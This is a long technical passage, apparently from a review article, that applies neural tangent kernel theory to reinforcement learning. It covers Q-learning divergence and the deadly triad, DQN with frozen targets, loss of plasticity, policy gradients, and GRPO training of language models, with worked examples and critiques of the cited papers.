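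This version uses exact averages over the data. With random samples, the error falls only as 1/√T. For B = 1 and γ = 0.99, the first term is 160,000/T, so it takes 16 million exact steps to guarantee that this term falls to 0.01. Halving the width term that shrinks most slowly takes 16 times as many neurons. Like the supervised width theorems, the result is more useful for showing that convergence is possible than for estimating how long a practical run will take.

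For the rich regime, Agazzi and Lu study the mean-field limit of networks with one hidden layer, where neurons can specialise. Unlike in the lazy regime, they don't prove that training converges. They do prove that if it converges, it reaches the true value function, provided that the neurons can together represent any function and their initial weights are spread widely enough.

### Q-learning and the deadly triad

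An agent needs to compare actions to improve its behaviour. Q-learning estimates Q(s, a), the value of taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards. Its target is r + γ max Q(s′, a′), where the maximum is over the next actions a′. The agent usually learns from actions it would no longer choose, because it was exploring or because the data are old. Step 3 of the convergence argument no longer applies to this kind of learning, called off-policy learning.

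Cai and colleagues extend their theorem to Q-learning with an additional assumption that they call strong. A change in the weights must not change the best action's value by much more than it changes the values of the actions in the data. Suppose two actions in one state have values w and 2w, with w positive. At γ = 0.9, the assumption holds only if the exploring agent already takes the second, better action at least about 75% of the time, and such an agent has less need to learn.

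Achiam, Knight and Abbeel (2019), in *Towards Characterizing Divergence in Deep Q-Learning*, expand one Q-learning step to first order and get

Q′ = Q + ηKD(T*Q − Q),

where T*Q is the list of targets. Reinforcement learning researchers call the combination of function approximation, off-policy data and targets built from predictions the "deadly triad". In the formula they appear as K, D and T*Q, multiplied together.

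Achiam and colleagues then ask when a step with a fixed kernel must bring any two sets of Q-values closer together. Besides a small learning rate, their condition requires

(1 + γ) Σ |Kᵢⱼ|dⱼ ≤ (1 − γ)Kᵢᵢdᵢ for every state-action pair i,

where the sum runs over all other pairs j. With equal frequencies and γ = 0.99, the kernel values between a pair and all the others must add up to at most 0.5% of its value with itself. The network would have to be almost a lookup table. Achiam and colleagues call the condition "extremely restrictive" and doubt that it can explain why simpler linear methods succeed. Failing it is no forecast of divergence either. *Deep Reinforcement Learning and the Deadly Triad* starts from the many successes of deep Q-learning, and the 2018 study hypothesises that unbounded divergence is uncommon with conventional networks.

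The kernel is more useful for comparing designs. Achiam and colleagues computed it at initialisation for networks with one to four hidden layers, using 1,000 state-action pairs from each of three simulated robots. Kernel values between different pairs, relative to the diagonal, tended to grow with depth. They were often largest for ReLU networks and low for networks with sine nonlinearities, which suggested that updates in sine networks would change the Q-values more nearly in the intended direction. Measurements during training with TD3, a standard algorithm, supported this. But the sine networks generally performed worse, using settings tuned for ReLU, so the initial kernel did not predict which agent would do better.

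The PreQN algorithm is designed to make each update resemble a lookup table's. For each batch, it solves KZ = δ for Z and uses Z in place of the errors δ, which cancels the influence of the batch's examples on one another. PreQN doesn't use the usual stabilising devices. On five simulated control tasks, it did better than TD3 and another standard method on some and worse on others. It ran more than 50% slower than the second of these methods.

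PreQN with ReLU networks still occasionally diverged, possibly because it cancels the influence of updates only within a batch, so an update can still change the values of next states outside the batch. In the two-state example, K₁₁ is already 1 and state 2 never appears in a batch, so PreQN's correction would change nothing and the values would still grow.

### Forecasting divergence from recorded data

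In offline reinforcement learning, the agent learns only from recorded experience, so it can't find out that a value is wrong by acting on it. A warning before or early in training would therefore be valuable. *Understanding, Predicting and Better Resolving Q-Value Divergence in Offline-RL* (2023) addresses this problem.

The calculation for two states generalises directly. Let X be the recorded state-action pairs and X′ the pairs that the agent would choose in the recorded next states. Write e = Q(X) − r − γQ(X′) for the errors. While the choices X′ stay the same and every record has equal weight,

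de/dt = −[K(X, X) − γK(X′, X)]e.

If the kernel is fixed and the matrix in brackets has an eigenvalue with a negative real part, almost any initial error eventually grows. One can compute this matrix from the initial network and the recorded data to forecast, before training, whether the error will grow. Recomputing it during training shows whether the current state is unstable.

Even when the forecast has the right direction, its speed can be badly wrong. If the weight w in the two-state model is replaced with a product ab, starting from a = b with ab = 0.5, the initial kernel values are again K₁₁ = 1 and K₂₁ = 2. A fixed kernel therefore predicts that v₁ grows from 0.5 to 1.36 by time 1.25. The kernel actually grows along with the values, so v₁ obeys dv₁/dt = 1.6v₁² and becomes infinite at time 1.25. The eigenvalue test correctly predicts divergence, but the fixed-kernel solution does not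 show how soon it happens.

The test also depends on how the best actions change. As Q-values grow, the maximum may switch to actions far from the data, which changes X′ and therefore the kernel values. *When Data Geometry Meets Deep Function* (Li, Zhan and colleagues, 2022) uses the fixed-kernel theory to bound how much a Q-value can differ from the Q-value at the nearest recorded pair. The bound grows as √d for small distances d and in proportion to d for large ones. In tests on a one-dimensional walk, errors tended to be low within or near the region spanned by the data and could be large outside it. The bound limits how sharply the function can vary, so it doesn't rule out large errors when the value at the recorded pair is wrong.

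### Generalisation between states

Small kernel values between states favour stability, but they also prevent the agent from applying what it learned in one state to another. In *Learning Dynamics and Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, Lyle, Rowland and colleagues (2022) argue that temporal-difference learning itself pushes networks towards weak generalisation.

Their argument begins with the lookup table. If all states receive updates equally often, the table learns each eigenvector of P independently, and the error in a pattern with eigenvalue λ shrinks at the rate 1 − γλ. Smooth patterns, which change little from a state to its successor, have λ near 1, so the table learns them slowly. If two states alternate, for example, the average of their values has λ = 1 and the difference has λ = −1. With γ = 0.9, the rates are 0.1 and 1.9, so the table learns the difference 19 times faster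 than the average. Monte Carlo updates would learn both at the same rate.

A neural kernel usually has the opposite effect. The two nearly identical inputs from earlier had kernel eigenvalues of 1.98 for the average and 0.02 for the difference. If those inputs are the two alternating states, the combined rates are 0.198 and 0.038. Temporal-difference learning therefore slows learning of the average tenfold and nearly doubles the rate for the difference, which cuts the ratio between the two rates from 99 to about 5.

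The squared temporal-difference error also weights an error in the difference 361 times as heavily as an error of the same size in the average. Lyle and colleagues suggest that this encourages networks to fit jagged components early, and so to learn representations that separate neighbouring states.

This last step goes beyond the fixed-kernel calculation, where representations can't change, so it needs experimental support. Lyle and colleagues measured how much an update for one state affects predictions for others. On tasks with frequent rewards, networks trained by temporal-difference learning generalised less between states than untrained networks, and their updates resembled those of a lookup table. Networks trained with policy gradients, which adjust the policy directly, generalised more. In another test, they trained networks on rapidly varying targets, then fine-tuned them on a value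 function. These networks interpolated badly between their training states.

The comparison with untrained networks is the most informative, because a lazy network would have kept its initial generalisation. Temporal-difference learning therefore moved these networks out of the lazy regime, towards the kernel that makes learning stable. Lyle and colleagues found a partial remedy in distillation, which trains a new network to copy the finished policy. Distillation improved performance on unfamiliar levels in a set of computer-generated games and made policies more robust to altered inputs. The copying stage has fixed targets, which removes the pressure that the lookup-table calculation describes.

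### Replay, frozen targets and a closed form

Deep Q-networks (DQN) add two devices to Q-learning. A replay buffer stores past experience, and training on random batches from it breaks up the correlation between consecutive steps. A target network computes the training targets, using a copy of the main network's weights that stays fixed until the next update.

Between refreshes of the frozen copy, the training targets are fixed, so the supervised solution applies. *Bridging Neural Tangent Kernel Analysis and Reinforcement Learning for Deep Function Approximation* (St-Arnaud, Carvalho and Farnadi, 2026) uses this to follow an infinitely wide ReLU network through a sequence of batches. Each batch starts from the function that the previous one produced, and its targets combine the rewards with the frozen copy's predictions. The analysis assumes that the current state and action determine the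 next state. Applying the formula to a whole run still requires generating the batches, because the agent's choices determine what enters the buffer. The formula is therefore more useful for simulating an infinitely wide agent than for predicting its training from the initial conditions.

St-Arnaud and colleagues state that, to their knowledge, they are the first to extend tangent kernel theory to reinforcement learning with changing batches and temporal-difference updates. The claim holds only for their explicit formula joining successive batches with periodically frozen targets, which the earlier works discussed here lack. By 2019, Agazzi and Lu had analysed temporal-difference learning in the lazy regime, Cai and colleagues had proved rates for random samples, and Achiam and colleagues had written the kernel update for replayed data. St-Arnaud and colleagues cite none of these three in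 their 2026 paper, but they credit Lyle and colleagues with an earlier closed form in which the targets move continuously. Their proof that the kernel stays constant closely follows that of Jacot and colleagues, whose theorem already allowed a changing training signal.

The values can fail to converge even when every batch is fitted perfectly. In the two-state example with K₂₁ = 2, refreshing the target and then training to completion multiplies the gap v₁ − γv₂ by 1.8. If refreshes are 5 time units apart, the gap grows by a factor of 1.79 in each period, compared with 55 when the target moves continuously. Freezing the target between refreshes therefore makes the divergence much slower but doesn't stop it. With K₂₁ = −2, the gap would shrink if the target moved continuously, but freezing the target makes the gap change sign and grow in size by a factor of 1.78 each period.

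St-Arnaud and colleagues cite a 2024 result by Che and colleagues that periodic target updates converge for linear models with enough parameters, under assumptions they describe as mild. The two-state example shows that some such assumption is needed.

The experiments used the closed form in place of a network, in a small grid world where the agent has to pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. The training loss peaked whenever new data arrived, then quickly fell to near zero. These drops don't establish convergence, because the loss also falls to zero after every refresh in the diverging example. One would have to check that the peaks shrink or that the values approach the true ones. To prevent training from collapsing, St-Arnaud and colleagues had to pause data collection during training and restart a schedule of shrinking time steps after each pause. They didn't compare the formula's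 predictions with those of a trained network, so the experiments don't show how well the formula describes one.

They also used the formula to guide exploration. An optimisation program searched the grid's possible states and actions for those with the highest or lowest predicted values and added them to the buffer. After 1,000 learning steps on an 8 × 8 grid, the average scores were as follows:

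| Method | Without the search | With the search |
|---|---|---|
| DQN | 0.0 | 0.10 |
| Variant that chooses actions more randomly | 0.74 | 1.02 |

The search received a complete description of the possible grid states and could observe the reward at any state it found, whereas the ordinary agents had to reach states by acting. Some of the improvement may come from this extra information, so the scores are weak evidence about the kernel formula.

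### Loss of plasticity

A network trained for a long time on changing data and targets may fit new targets more slowly, or stop being able to fit them. Researchers call this loss of plasticity. It matters in reinforcement learning because the states the agent visits and their values both change as the policy improves.

A linearised network trained by gradient flow can't lose plasticity, because how quickly it learns new targets depends only on the kernel and the new data, and the kernel doesn't change during training. The closed form for successive batches therefore rules out any loss of plasticity.

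The fixed-kernel approximation doesn't capture failures like that of the balanced linear network discussed earlier, which can't relearn when its target changes sign. A value estimate that has to change sign when the policy changes would get stuck in the same way. An agent can therefore stop learning without diverging, and measuring the kernel at initialisation wouldn't reveal this.

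## Policy gradients and reinforcement learning of language models

An agent can also learn which actions to choose without first learning values. In a policy-gradient method, a network gives each action a score, and training makes well-rewarded actions more likely. Developers use such methods to train language models on human preferences and on problems with checkable answers.

### How one update changes the policy

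Let z(s) be the list of scores in state s, and π(s) the probabilities that a softmax function makes from them. REINFORCE, the simplest policy-gradient method, runs the current policy for an episode and records the return Gₖ, the discounted reward that follows step k. It then makes each action aₖ more likely in proportion to its return. With gradient flow, the derivation again takes three lines:

1. dθ/dt = Σₖ Gₖ ∇log π(aₖ | sₖ)
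2. dz(s)/dt = Σₖ Gₖ K(s, sₖ) (e(aₖ) − π(sₖ))
3. d log π(s)/dt = A(s) dz(s)/dt

Here e(a) is a list with 1 at action a and 0 elsewhere, K is the tangent kernel for the scores, and A subtracts the probability-weighted average, as it did for fine-tuning.

The state s doesn't have to appear in the episode. Varga, Kulcsár and Haghir Chehreghani (2021), in *Constrained Policy Gradient Method for Safe and Fast Reinforcement Learning*, use this to control what an agent learns. They choose states where the right behaviour is known, solve linear equations for the artificial returns that would produce it in the next update, and add those returns to the batch. They tested the method on small simulated tasks, balancing a pole and landing a spacecraft. The kernel has to be accurate for only one update, but they warn that large artificial returns can make the real change differ from the calculated one.

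The equation stays nonlinear even when K is fixed, because the policy determines which states and actions enter the sum and the softmax makes π(sₖ) a nonlinear function of the scores. St-Arnaud and colleagues derived a closed-form solution for value learning with frozen targets, but the same steps don't give one here.

The choice of which kernel to hold fixed also matters. Varga and colleagues use the kernel of the probabilities, and say that repeated training on the same batch makes a probability x follow dx/dt = β/x. If β were constant, x would grow fastest when it is small and would eventually pass 1. A softmax prevents this because the kernel of the probabilities shrinks near 0 and 1. With two actions and a lookup table, the rate is proportional to x(1 − x)², so a rare action gains probability slowly.

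### Two actions and a lookup table

Suppose there is one state with two actions, and only the first earns a reward, of 1. Let z be the preference for the first action, so that π = 1/(1 + exp(−z)), and store z directly as the only parameter. The kernel is then exactly 1 throughout training. The agent picks the first action with probability π, and each such choice pushes z up by an amount proportional to 1 − π. On average,

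dz/dt = π(1 − π).

The rate is 0.25 at π = 0.5 and 0.0099 at π = 0.01, about 25 times lower. The probability itself changes at the rate π²(1 − π)², which is about 640 times lower at π = 0.01 than at π = 0.5.

A supervised learner that knows the right action doesn't have to find it by chance. With cross-entropy, its preference changes at the rate 1 − π. The times to reach π = 0.5 are as follows:

| Starting probability | Policy gradient | Supervised training |
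|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 13.3 | 3.1 |
| 0.01 | 108 | 5.6 |
| 0.001 | 1,013 | 7.9 |

The kernel is the same in both columns. The difference comes from sampling, which makes the waiting time grow roughly as one over the starting probability.

Sampling also changes how states interfere with each other. Suppose the agent visits two such states equally often and chooses correctly half the time in state A but only 1% of the time in state B. Let the kernel be 1 within each state and −0.1 between them. The preference for the right action in B changes at a rate of 0.0099 − 0.1 × 0.25 ≈ −0.015, so the agent gets worse in B. It starts to improve there only once it chooses correctly in A about 90% of the time. With supervised training, the rate in B would be 0.94 from the start.

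*The RL Perceptron* (Patel, Lee and colleagues, 2023) reviews theoretical work on policy gradients in wide networks with one hidden layer, which assumes either the lazy regime or the mean-field limit. Mean-field analyses have proved global convergence, but this can be a weak guarantee. In the two-action example, gradient flow approaches π = 1 from any positive starting probability, but it may take arbitrarily long.

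### The RL perceptron

Patel and colleagues derived equations for the typical speed of policy learning in a very simple agent, which they call the student. The student receives an input x of D random Gaussian numbers and chooses between two actions by the sign of w · x, where w is its weight vector. A hidden teacher with weights w* determines the right choice in the same way. An episode has T choices, and in the basic version the student receives a reward only if all of them are right.

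After each episode, the student adds its inputs to w, each multiplied by the action taken on that input and by the return. This rule simplifies REINFORCE, which has no usable gradient when the policy is a hard sign function. Simulations with a smooth policy and the exact gradient behaved qualitatively the same way.

When D is large, two numbers describe the student: R, the overlap w · w*/D, and Q, the squared length w · w/D. Let ρ = R/√Q be the cosine of the angle between student and teacher, and let P be the probability of one right choice, which is 1 minus that angle divided by 180°. With learning rate η and no penalty for failure,

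dR/dα ≈ 0.40 η (1 + ρ) P^(T−1)

dQ/dα ≈ 0.80 η √Q (1 + ρ) P^(T−1) + (η²/T) P^T,

where α is the number of episodes divided by D.

The factor P^(T−1) plays the same role as π in the two-action example. An untrained student has P = ½, so with 12 choices the factor is 1/2,048. The factor rises to 0.31 when the student gets 90% of single choices right. Learning therefore starts with a long plateau and then speeds up sharply, and longer episodes lengthen the plateau. A perceptron trained on the right answers has no such plateau.

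The student's score is linear in its weights, so its tangent kernel is fixed at x · x′/D and the plateau comes entirely from sampling and reward. Patel and colleagues contrast their model with lazy networks, which they expect to have trouble finding the teacher's direction, but lazy networks also have a fixed kernel.

One can solve the equations before training, given the task, the learning rate and the starting values of R and Q. Their predictions closely matched simulations with D = 900 under several reward rules. A penalty for failed episodes shortens the plateau, but too large a penalty creates a second stable solution with poor accuracy, and the student usually reaches it from a random start. Similarly, when episodes are rewarded for at least n correct choices out of 13, a lower n speeds up early learning but reduces final accuracy, because the student is also rewarded for some wrong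 choices.

They checked this trade-off between speed and accuracy on two video games played from pixels. In a modified version of Bossfight, the agent had to dodge projectiles for 100 time steps, and extra lives made the reward easier to earn. Agents trained with one life learned more slowly than agents trained with four but eventually did better. Part of their advantage may come from the test episodes, which also allowed only one life.

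Deep-network agents playing Pong also learned more slowly when they had to survive longer for a reward. Later in training, agents trained on episodes of 50 and 70 steps improved faster than those trained on shorter ones, but the runs ended before any group reached its final accuracy. In both games, unlike in the solvable model, an agent's actions affect what it sees next. The checks therefore support the qualitative trade-off outside the model's assumptions, but they don't test the equations' numerical predictions.

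### Loss of diversity in language models

For a language model, the state is the prompt plus the text so far, the action is the next token, and the reward usually depends on the whole response. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a widely used method, samples several responses to each prompt, subtracts the group's average reward from each response's reward, and divides the result by the standard deviation of the group's rewards.

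This division speeds up learning from rare successes. With two actions and a large group, the rate becomes √(π(1 − π)), so learning at π = 0.01 is only 5 times slower than at π = 0.5, compared with 25 times slower without it. But small groups often contain no successes. At a success rate of 1%, 92% of groups of eight contain only failures and produce no update.

Reinforcement learning tends to make a model's responses less varied. Tomihari (2026), in *Learning Dynamics in RL Post-Training for Language Models*, looks for an explanation in the tangent kernel. The model's scores are Wφ(x), where φ(x) is the last hidden representation of the text x and W is the output matrix. The kernel then splits into

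K(x, x′) = (φ(x) · φ(x′)) I + W J(x) J(x′)ᵀ Wᵀ,

where J(x) contains the derivatives of φ(x) with respect to the earlier parameters. The representation part, (φ(x) · φ(x′)) I, comes from training W, and the rest, the gradient part, comes from training everything before it.

The representation part treats all tokens alike because it is a multiple of the identity. If φ(x) · φ(x′) is positive, rewarding a token after text x also raises its score after text x′, more than any other token's, whether or not it fits there. Tomihari found that the cosine between representations of 500 prompts averaged 0.61 in Pythia-2.8B and 0.66 in Qwen2.5-3B, and was never negative. He argues that a model mostly samples tokens it already favours, so positive rewards strengthen its existing preferences.

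That argument is incomplete, because the pushes can cancel. If three tokens have probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 and each earns a reward of 1, the most likely token is pushed up most often, but by less each time, because the size of the push is proportional to 1 minus the token's probability. Averaged over samples, the push on every score is zero. Diversity falls systematically at first order only if the differences in reward favour likely responses, although random sampling could also concentrate the probabilities over many finite steps. GRPO subtracts the average reward, so it gives about as much weight to pushing responses down as to pushing them up.

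Tomihari's experiments confirm the loss of diversity. He trained Pythia-2.8B with GRPO for six epochs, using a published reward model to score its responses. The entropy of the first token, which measures how evenly the model spreads its probability, fell at every epoch, and the responses became more alike in meaning and style. When the models were compared on the best of N responses, the trained model's advantage over the original shrank as N grew. Training therefore improved the model partly by making it more likely to give good responses that it could already produce.

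After one epoch of training on data split by reward, entropy averaged 1.52 for the high-reward group and 2.44 for the low-reward group. Tomihari attributes the loss of diversity mainly to high-reward samples. Establishing this would also require the entropies before training, since the high-reward prompts could have started with lower entropy.

The analysis led him to train the output matrix alone for one epoch before training the whole model. The first stage barely raised the reward, but the next epoch raised it more than ordinary training did. This fits his view that the output matrix shapes the gradient part of the kernel. However, the two-stage method had an extra epoch, and representations moved about as far as in ordinary training.

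### What happens when training punishes wrong answers

GRPO pushes down the probability of every token in a wrong response, including correct steps before the mistake. *On the Effect of Negative Gradient in Group Relative Deep Reinforcement Optimization* (Deng, Ren et al., 2025) shows that this can leave correct responses barely more likely than before, or even less likely.

Their explanation uses the representation part of the kernel. Lowering the probability of a token in a wrong response lowers the probability of a correct response most when the two responses have similar hidden representations and prediction errors at the tokens being compared. If every response in a group contains the same opening step, the updates to that step cancel exactly, because GRPO's adjusted rewards add up to zero. The theorem treats each hidden representation as a free variable instead of the output of shared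 layers, so it leaves out most of the gradient part.

Deng and colleagues tested the theory on single updates. For each maths question, they sampled eight responses, took one GRPO step from the original weights, and measured how the log-probability of the correct responses changed. They ranked the questions by a score calculated from the representations and prediction errors, and compared that ranking with the ranking by measured change.

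| Overlap between the rankings | DeepSeek-1.5B, 57 questions | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, 47 questions |
|---|---|---|
| Worst 10, kernel-style score | 50% | 60% |
| Worst 10, random ranking | 17.5% | 21.3% |
| Worst 15, kernel-style score | 75% | 75% |
| Worst 15, random ranking | 26.3% | 31.9% |

The score is available before the update, so this is a successful forecast, but only of which questions do badly in one step. *On Group Relative Policy Optimization Collapse in Agent Search* (2025) extends the theorem to models that use tools. It identifies two conditions that make the problem worse: wrong responses that resemble correct ones, and low-probability wrong responses, which produce larger prediction errors.

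Deng and colleagues also used the score to reduce the penalty on the tokens that do the most harm. Across five maths benchmarks, this raised average accuracy from 41.1% to 41.9% for Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B and from 33.9% to 36.3% for Qwen2.5-3B. The larger gain is fragile because it comes entirely from five more correct answers on one benchmark, AMC, where each question is worth 2.5 points. Removing the penalty entirely lowered the average for Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B by 1.3 points, so penalising wrong answers is useful overall.

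The kernel can also serve as a training signal. *Gradients Know What Outcomes Don't* (2026) rewards a response when its output-layer gradients are similar to those of an expert's answer. Like the score of Deng and colleagues, this similarity combines agreement between prediction errors with agreement between hidden representations. Neither method needs a fixed kernel, because one can recompute it as the model changes.

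### How far the weights move

Using the kernel for a whole run would require it to stay nearly fixed, and some measurements of the weights seem to suggest that it might. *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that training changes only 5% to 30% of the parameters. The changed parameters lie in nearly all the weight matrices, and runs with different random seeds, data or algorithms overlap in which ones they change far more than chance would produce. The changes to each matrix are also nearly full-rank. (Sparse changes can have full rank. Changing only the diagonal of a 1,000 × 1,000 matrix affects 0.1% of its entries.)

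Some of this sparsity depends on the number format used to store the weights. Many runs use bfloat16, a 16-bit format with widely spaced values. Around 0.02 the spacing is about 0.00012, so a stored weight changes only after its updates add up to half of that. At the learning rate of 10⁻⁷ that Tomihari used, Adam would need about 600 steps in the same direction to change such a weight. *The Path Not Taken* (2025) concludes that the format exaggerates the visible sparsity but doesn't cause the underlying pattern. It finds that reinforcement learning updates tend to fall outside the principal weights, which dominate each matrix's leading directions.

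Rounding affects training as well as measurement. *Closing the BF16-FP16 Convergence Speed Gap in RL Post-Training with Stochastic Rounding* (2026) finds that bfloat16 weights "stick" at typical learning rates, which makes training slower than with FP16, a more finely spaced 16-bit format. A higher learning rate restores the speed but moves the model further from the original. Stochastic rounding, which rounds up or down at random with probabilities that preserve the average, also restores the speed and moves the model about as far as FP16 does. Two runs on the same task and model can therefore reach the same reward with different amounts of movement.

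### Why small weight changes don't show a fixed kernel

Measuring how many weights change, and how far they move, doesn't show whether the representations stayed fixed. For example, suppose the toy network abx starts with a = b = 0.1 and has a million extra weights of size 1 that affect only other inputs. Training a and b to 1 changes about two weights in a million and moves the weight vector by about 0.13% of its length, but the kernel value at x = 1 grows a hundredfold. In the RL perceptron, by contrast, the weights can change completely without affecting the kernel.

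What matters is how much the gradients change while the outputs change as much as training requires. Tomihari measured changes in hidden representations, but the comparison was between two training methods, so it doesn't show whether either left the representations nearly fixed. Direct tests would use the model just before reinforcement learning as the starting point:

- Compute the kernel on a fixed set of texts before and after training, and compare its size, alignment and small eigenvalues. The texts must be the same both times, because the trained model writes different ones.
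- Compare the hidden representations of those texts at every layer. This can reveal a change in representations directly, but unchanged representations on a few texts don't guarantee an unchanged kernel.
- Put the final weight change into the linearised network and compare its token probabilities with those of the trained model, as researchers did for supervised fine-tuning.
- Train the linearised network by reinforcement learning from the start, letting it sample its own responses. This tests whether a fixed kernel would have led to the same behaviour, including the same choice of data.

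The answer may depend on how long training lasts. *Divergence of Empirical Neural Tangent Kernel in Classification Problems* (2025) shows that a wide network's kernel doesn't converge to a fixed kernel with cross-entropy, although it does in regression. Policy gradients could have the same problem, because rewards for one action can increase its preference without limit. In the two-action example, z eventually grows as the logarithm of time.

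Many methods add a penalty for moving away from the original policy, which gives training a finite endpoint. For two actions whose rewards differ by 1, a penalty coefficient of λ lets the preference rise by at most 1/λ. With Tomihari's value of 0.05, the limit is 20, enough to raise a probability of 0.01 to more than 0.999999. The penalty doesn't by itself keep the model close enough to its starting point for the kernel to stay fixed.
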